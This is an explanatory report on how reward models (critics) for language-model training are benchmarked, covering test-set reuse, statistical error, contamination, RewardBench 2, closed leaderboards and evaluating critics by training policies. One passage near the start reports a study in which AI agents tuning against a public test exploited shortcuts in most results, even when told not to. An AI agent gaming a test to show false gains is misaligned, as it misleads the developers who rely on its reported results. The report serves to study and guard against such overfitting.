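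Policy training needs prompts that the critic wasn't trained on. A critic is usually more accurate on its own training prompts, so reusing them would overstate how well it guides the policy. The new prompts should still be of the same kind as the critic's. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that policies did much worse when the critic had learned from a different mixture of prompts than the policy.

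To freeze the test set, the developer can store its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A log of every test should record the date, the version of the critic, the reason for the test and the score, including for unpublished versions. Readers can then see how many attempts came before the reported result.

If an AI agent is tuning the critic, it should not have access to the final test. Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents a public test score to improve on three tasks, each with a shortcut that would fail on a hidden test. LLM judges classified 57.1% of the results as exploiting the shortcut. Telling the agents to avoid such shortcuts reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. This is a harsh setting because the agents had access to the public test's answers, but the hidden test revealed false gains that the public test missed.

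### How far luck can move a score

If a critic's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent items, the standard error of its score is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, the score falls within two standard errors of the true accuracy. For critics that are right 80% of the time, three test sizes from this report give:

| Test | Items | Standard error | Expected inflation from picking the best of 20 |
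|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 154 | 3.2 points | 6.0 points |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |

The last column assumes that a developer tests 20 equally good critics and reports the highest score. If their errors are independent, the highest score is on average 1.87 standard errors too high. On RewardBench, the developer would report about 81.4% for a critic that is right 80% of the time. Critics trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If the errors of each pair of critics have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 1.4 points to about 1.0.

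The remedy is to pick the winner using the selection data and then run it once on the test data.

Test items that share a prompt aren't independent, and the simple formula then makes a score look more precise than it is. With $m$ pairs per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between the critic's errors on them, $n$ pairs are worth only:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 1,000 pairs come from 200 prompts and the correlation between pairs from the same prompt is 0.5, they measure accuracy only as precisely as 333 independent pairs. The standard error at 80% accuracy rises from 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points. A developer with money for 1,000 labels would therefore do better to spread them over 1,000 prompts.

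Comparing two critics on the same items is more precise than comparing their separate error ranges, because items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose two critics disagree on 200 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, and the first is right on 115 and the second on 85. The first leads by 30 pairs, or 1.0 percentage point. The standard error of that lead is about √200/2,985, or 0.5 percentage points, so the lead is probably real. Publishing the verdict on every item, not just the average, would let others make this calculation.

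### Using the same test repeatedly

A test set becomes selection data when researchers use it to choose between versions of a critic. For example, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried 28 factors for extrapolating the weights of their best critic and kept 1.52, which raised its RewardBench score from 93.7 to 94.1.

The paper doesn't identify the data used to compare the factors. The team chose saved versions of its critics by their RewardBench scores, so it probably chose the factor of 1.52 that way too. If so, 94.1 is a score on the same data used to select this critic, and the critic has no separate test score.

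The best of 28 equally good critics with independent errors would gain about 0.9 points from luck at this accuracy. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would gain about 0.4 points, which is the whole improvement. Critics with factors of 1.52 and 1.53 are nearly identical, so their errors probably correlate even more strongly, and luck may explain only part of the gain. The difference is too small for a few hundred fresh pairs to show whether it is real.

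Repeated testing does more damage when each score influences the next attempt. Suppose the test labels are coin flips, so that no critic can really beat 50%. Someone submits 100 sets of random guesses, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and lets the 100 sets vote on each item. Each set now agrees with the labels slightly more often than not, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined guesses would score about 74% on a test of 154 items and about 56% on one of 2,985. Prasad and colleagues cite an attack that climbed a public leaderboard by repeatedly querying its test data. Developers who keep whichever change raises the score do a weaker version of this, usually unintentionally.

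*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a reusable holdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can access the held-out data only through an algorithm that limits what each answer reveals. One version compares the results on the training and held-out data. If they are close, it returns the training result, which tells the analyst almost nothing about the held-out items. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget.

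For critics, this comparison could use the selection data instead of the training data, since accuracy on the training data is usually too high. The developer would get warnings about overfitting without seeing an exact test score every time.

This protection has limits. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) discusses methods whose data needs grow with the square root of the number of questions, and says this is nearly the best that any efficient method can do. A hundred times as many questions would need ten times as much data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a similar limit for the reusable holdout: the number of false hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. Developers can't work out from these growth rates alone how many times it is safe to use a particular test set. A small team may find it simpler to allow a few test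 runs per release and keep a second test set unopened.

### Public tests and decontamination

Anyone can run a public test, compare critics on the same items and look for mistakes. Because researchers could read the pairs in RewardBench, they found faults such as maths answers whose formatting gave away which one was correct.

Openness also makes it possible to find overlaps. After Wang, Bukharin and colleagues submitted their paper, a RewardBench maintainer told them that 42 of their training prompts shared seven consecutive words with a test prompt. Many shared only a template, such as an instruction to act as a novelist. The team removed all 42 and retrained the critic that had scored 93.7, and its score fell to 93.3. The check took little work, and the overlap seems to have had little effect on the score.

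*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* warns, however, that fixed test items may enter training data over time. Some makers of public tests include a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for when they filter training data. The string helps only if developers search for it and nobody has copied the items without it.

A public test can also become too easy. In 2025, Wang, Zeng and colleagues called RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the strongest critics, partly because the best scores exceeded 95%. They used RM-Bench and JudgeBench instead, where their best critics scored 82.4% and 73.7%. A few months later, Skywork reported 96% on RM-Bench for its flagship critic, whose JudgeBench score fell sharply in Wang's perturbation test. A harder public test may therefore stay useful for only a short time.

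A new benchmark may reuse existing data. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test of six qualities, including helpfulness and harmlessness, from two labelled sets, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained a small classifier to predict the labels from the frozen critic's hidden states. This can show what information a critic has about each quality, but a critic trained on HelpSteer may already have seen the test answers and their labels.

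### New prompts: RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mainly from unpublished prompts. About 70% came from chatbot users who had agreed to share their conversations. The team reduced about 3,000 candidates to 1,865 prompts and checked them for overlap with 20 common tests of language models. The overlap check keeps the benchmark separate from the policy tests whose results it is meant to predict, but it doesn't guarantee that the other 30% of the prompts were absent from critics' training data.

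Each ordinary item has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Four of the six categories cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths and safety. The fifth, "Focus", tests whether the critic prefers an answer that stays on the subject. The sixth, "Ties", has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, the critic must score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

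The team used programs to check whether answers followed precise instructions. For maths, it took a majority vote among models and then checked the results by hand. For factual accuracy, it kept a label only when two language models agreed, and people checked some examples. A critic trained on the same models' judgements could still have an unfair advantage on those labels.

These are four of the results from 2025:

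| Critic or judge | Average | Precise instructions | Maths | Factual accuracy | Ties | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 2025, 8 billion | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 98.4 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit, 72 billion | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 88.1 |
| Skywork 2024, 27 billion | 75.8 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 73.7 | 82.6 | 93.2 | 94.2 |

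The last critic had scored 93.8 on RewardBench. The new format is harder, so the 18-point drop doesn't show that the earlier score was inflated by that much. A critic that beats one wrong answer 93.8% of the time would beat all three only 82.5% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Better evidence of overfitting to the first benchmark is that scores on the two benchmarks agreed more closely for critics that Malik and colleagues had trained themselves than for other developers' critics. They suggest that some of the other developers' critics had fitted the first version.

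The average gives each category equal weight, although the ties category has only 102 prompts and the precise instructions category only 160. These small categories raise the standard error of the top score to about 1.1 points, so its 2.0-point lead over LMUnit is uncertain. Progress since then seems modest, as the reward that Weng and colleagues described in 2026 scored 85.1 with the help of a much larger judge.

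Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 predicts useful behaviour by having 113 critics choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other tests. The critics' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices. This is strong evidence that the benchmark can separate good critics from bad ones in best-of-n selection. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark ranks the top few correctly, because the 113 critics varied widely in quality and one policy wrote all the answers.

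The results of reinforcement learning were harder to predict from benchmark scores. The team trained the same policy with 17 critics. Critics that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, provided they suited the policy. Critics built from a different line of models than the policy often failed to improve it, even when they scored high. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top critic's training recipe to a model related to their policy. The shared errors described in the previous section are a reason to check the result with an unrelated critic.

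Collecting new prompts costs more than searching old ones, and the advantage doesn't last once the prompts and answers are public, because other developers can then train on them. Two new benchmarks may also measure quite different things. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, by Zhilin Wang, cites a result published by Skywork in which critics' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of only 0.03 with their scores on a set of human preferences from Chatbot Arena.

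### Closed tests and disclosure labels

Wang argues that at least some benchmarks should keep their data closed, as Scale AI does for its SEAL leaderboard. Developers can't easily train on items they have never seen, and the test doesn't depend on every developer honestly checking their training data for test items.

When a test set is closed, outsiders can't inspect its items, so a mistake in the labels could survive for years. They have to trust the organisation that runs the test, and that organisation has to pay for the computing. If a critic runs only on its developer's servers, the tester must send the prompts there, and the developer could record them. Each score returned also reveals some information about the test set. Closed tests therefore need limits on submissions and an independent audit of the labels.

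Disclosure labels take much less work. Wang wants leaderboards to label each critic as open-source (others can examine the training data), open-weight (the model can be downloaded, but the data may be secret), or closed. He compares the current situation to the used-car market in George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons". Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for good ones, so honest sellers leave. Similarly, a developer who publishes training data risks having someone publicly report contamination, while one who hides it can top a leaderboard.

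RewardBench had already used a contamination flag, but such a flag can penalise developers who publish their data, since people can most easily find overlaps there. Wang's labels avoid this by marking whether data is secret, but they don't measure contamination. Skywork's 2024 data was public and still contained thousands of matching prompts, while a developer with secret data may have removed every match. Readers can see from the labels whether they can check the data, but someone still has to check it for overlaps.

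### Training a policy and asking people

The most direct test is to train a policy with each critic and ask new people whether its answers have improved. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes how LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, did this in 2024. The team generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B. They used each of nine critics to pick the preferred answers for a separate DPO run, so the resulting policies differed only in the critic used. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the policies, without knowing which was which.

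| Critic used in training | Arena score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Athene, 70 billion | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (original Llama) | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork 2024, 27 billion | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The Skywork and Nemotron critics scored 93.8 and 92.0 on RewardBench, but people did not clearly prefer the policies trained with either critic to the original model. If the human preference scores use their usual scale, the best policy's 38-point lead over the original means it wins about 55% of comparisons.

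Accuracy on a separate set of human votes predicted the policies' success better than the other measures LMArena tried. On that set's hard prompts, the Skywork critic agreed with people 56.6% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a simple baseline that used length. LMArena also found that a critic's performance in its worst categories predicted the policies' success better than its average performance did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The team suggests that a policy can exploit any area where its critic is weak. But with only nine critics, a search over many measures could find a high correlation by chance.

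This approach takes a lot of computing time and many votes. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues needed 8 hours on an eight-processor machine to train a Bradley-Terry critic, but 50 to 64 hours to train a policy by reinforcement learning. LMArena collected about 1,350 votes per critic, and the ranges were still too wide to separate many of the policies. Malik and colleagues found that the result also depends on the training method and the starting policy, so a critic that fails with one policy may work well with another.

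An LLM judge is cheaper than human judges but brings back some of the dependence the test was meant to remove. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained the same policy with each of two critics, one trained on English and code and the other on multilingual data. The multilingual critic scored higher on RM-Bench (82.4% against 79.9%), but the policy trained with the English critic scored much higher on Arena-Hard (87.0 against 69.8). The English critic was also much more biased towards long answers, and the GPT-4 model that judged Arena-Hard may share that bias. Only new human judgements could show how much of the 17-point lead came from more useful answers.
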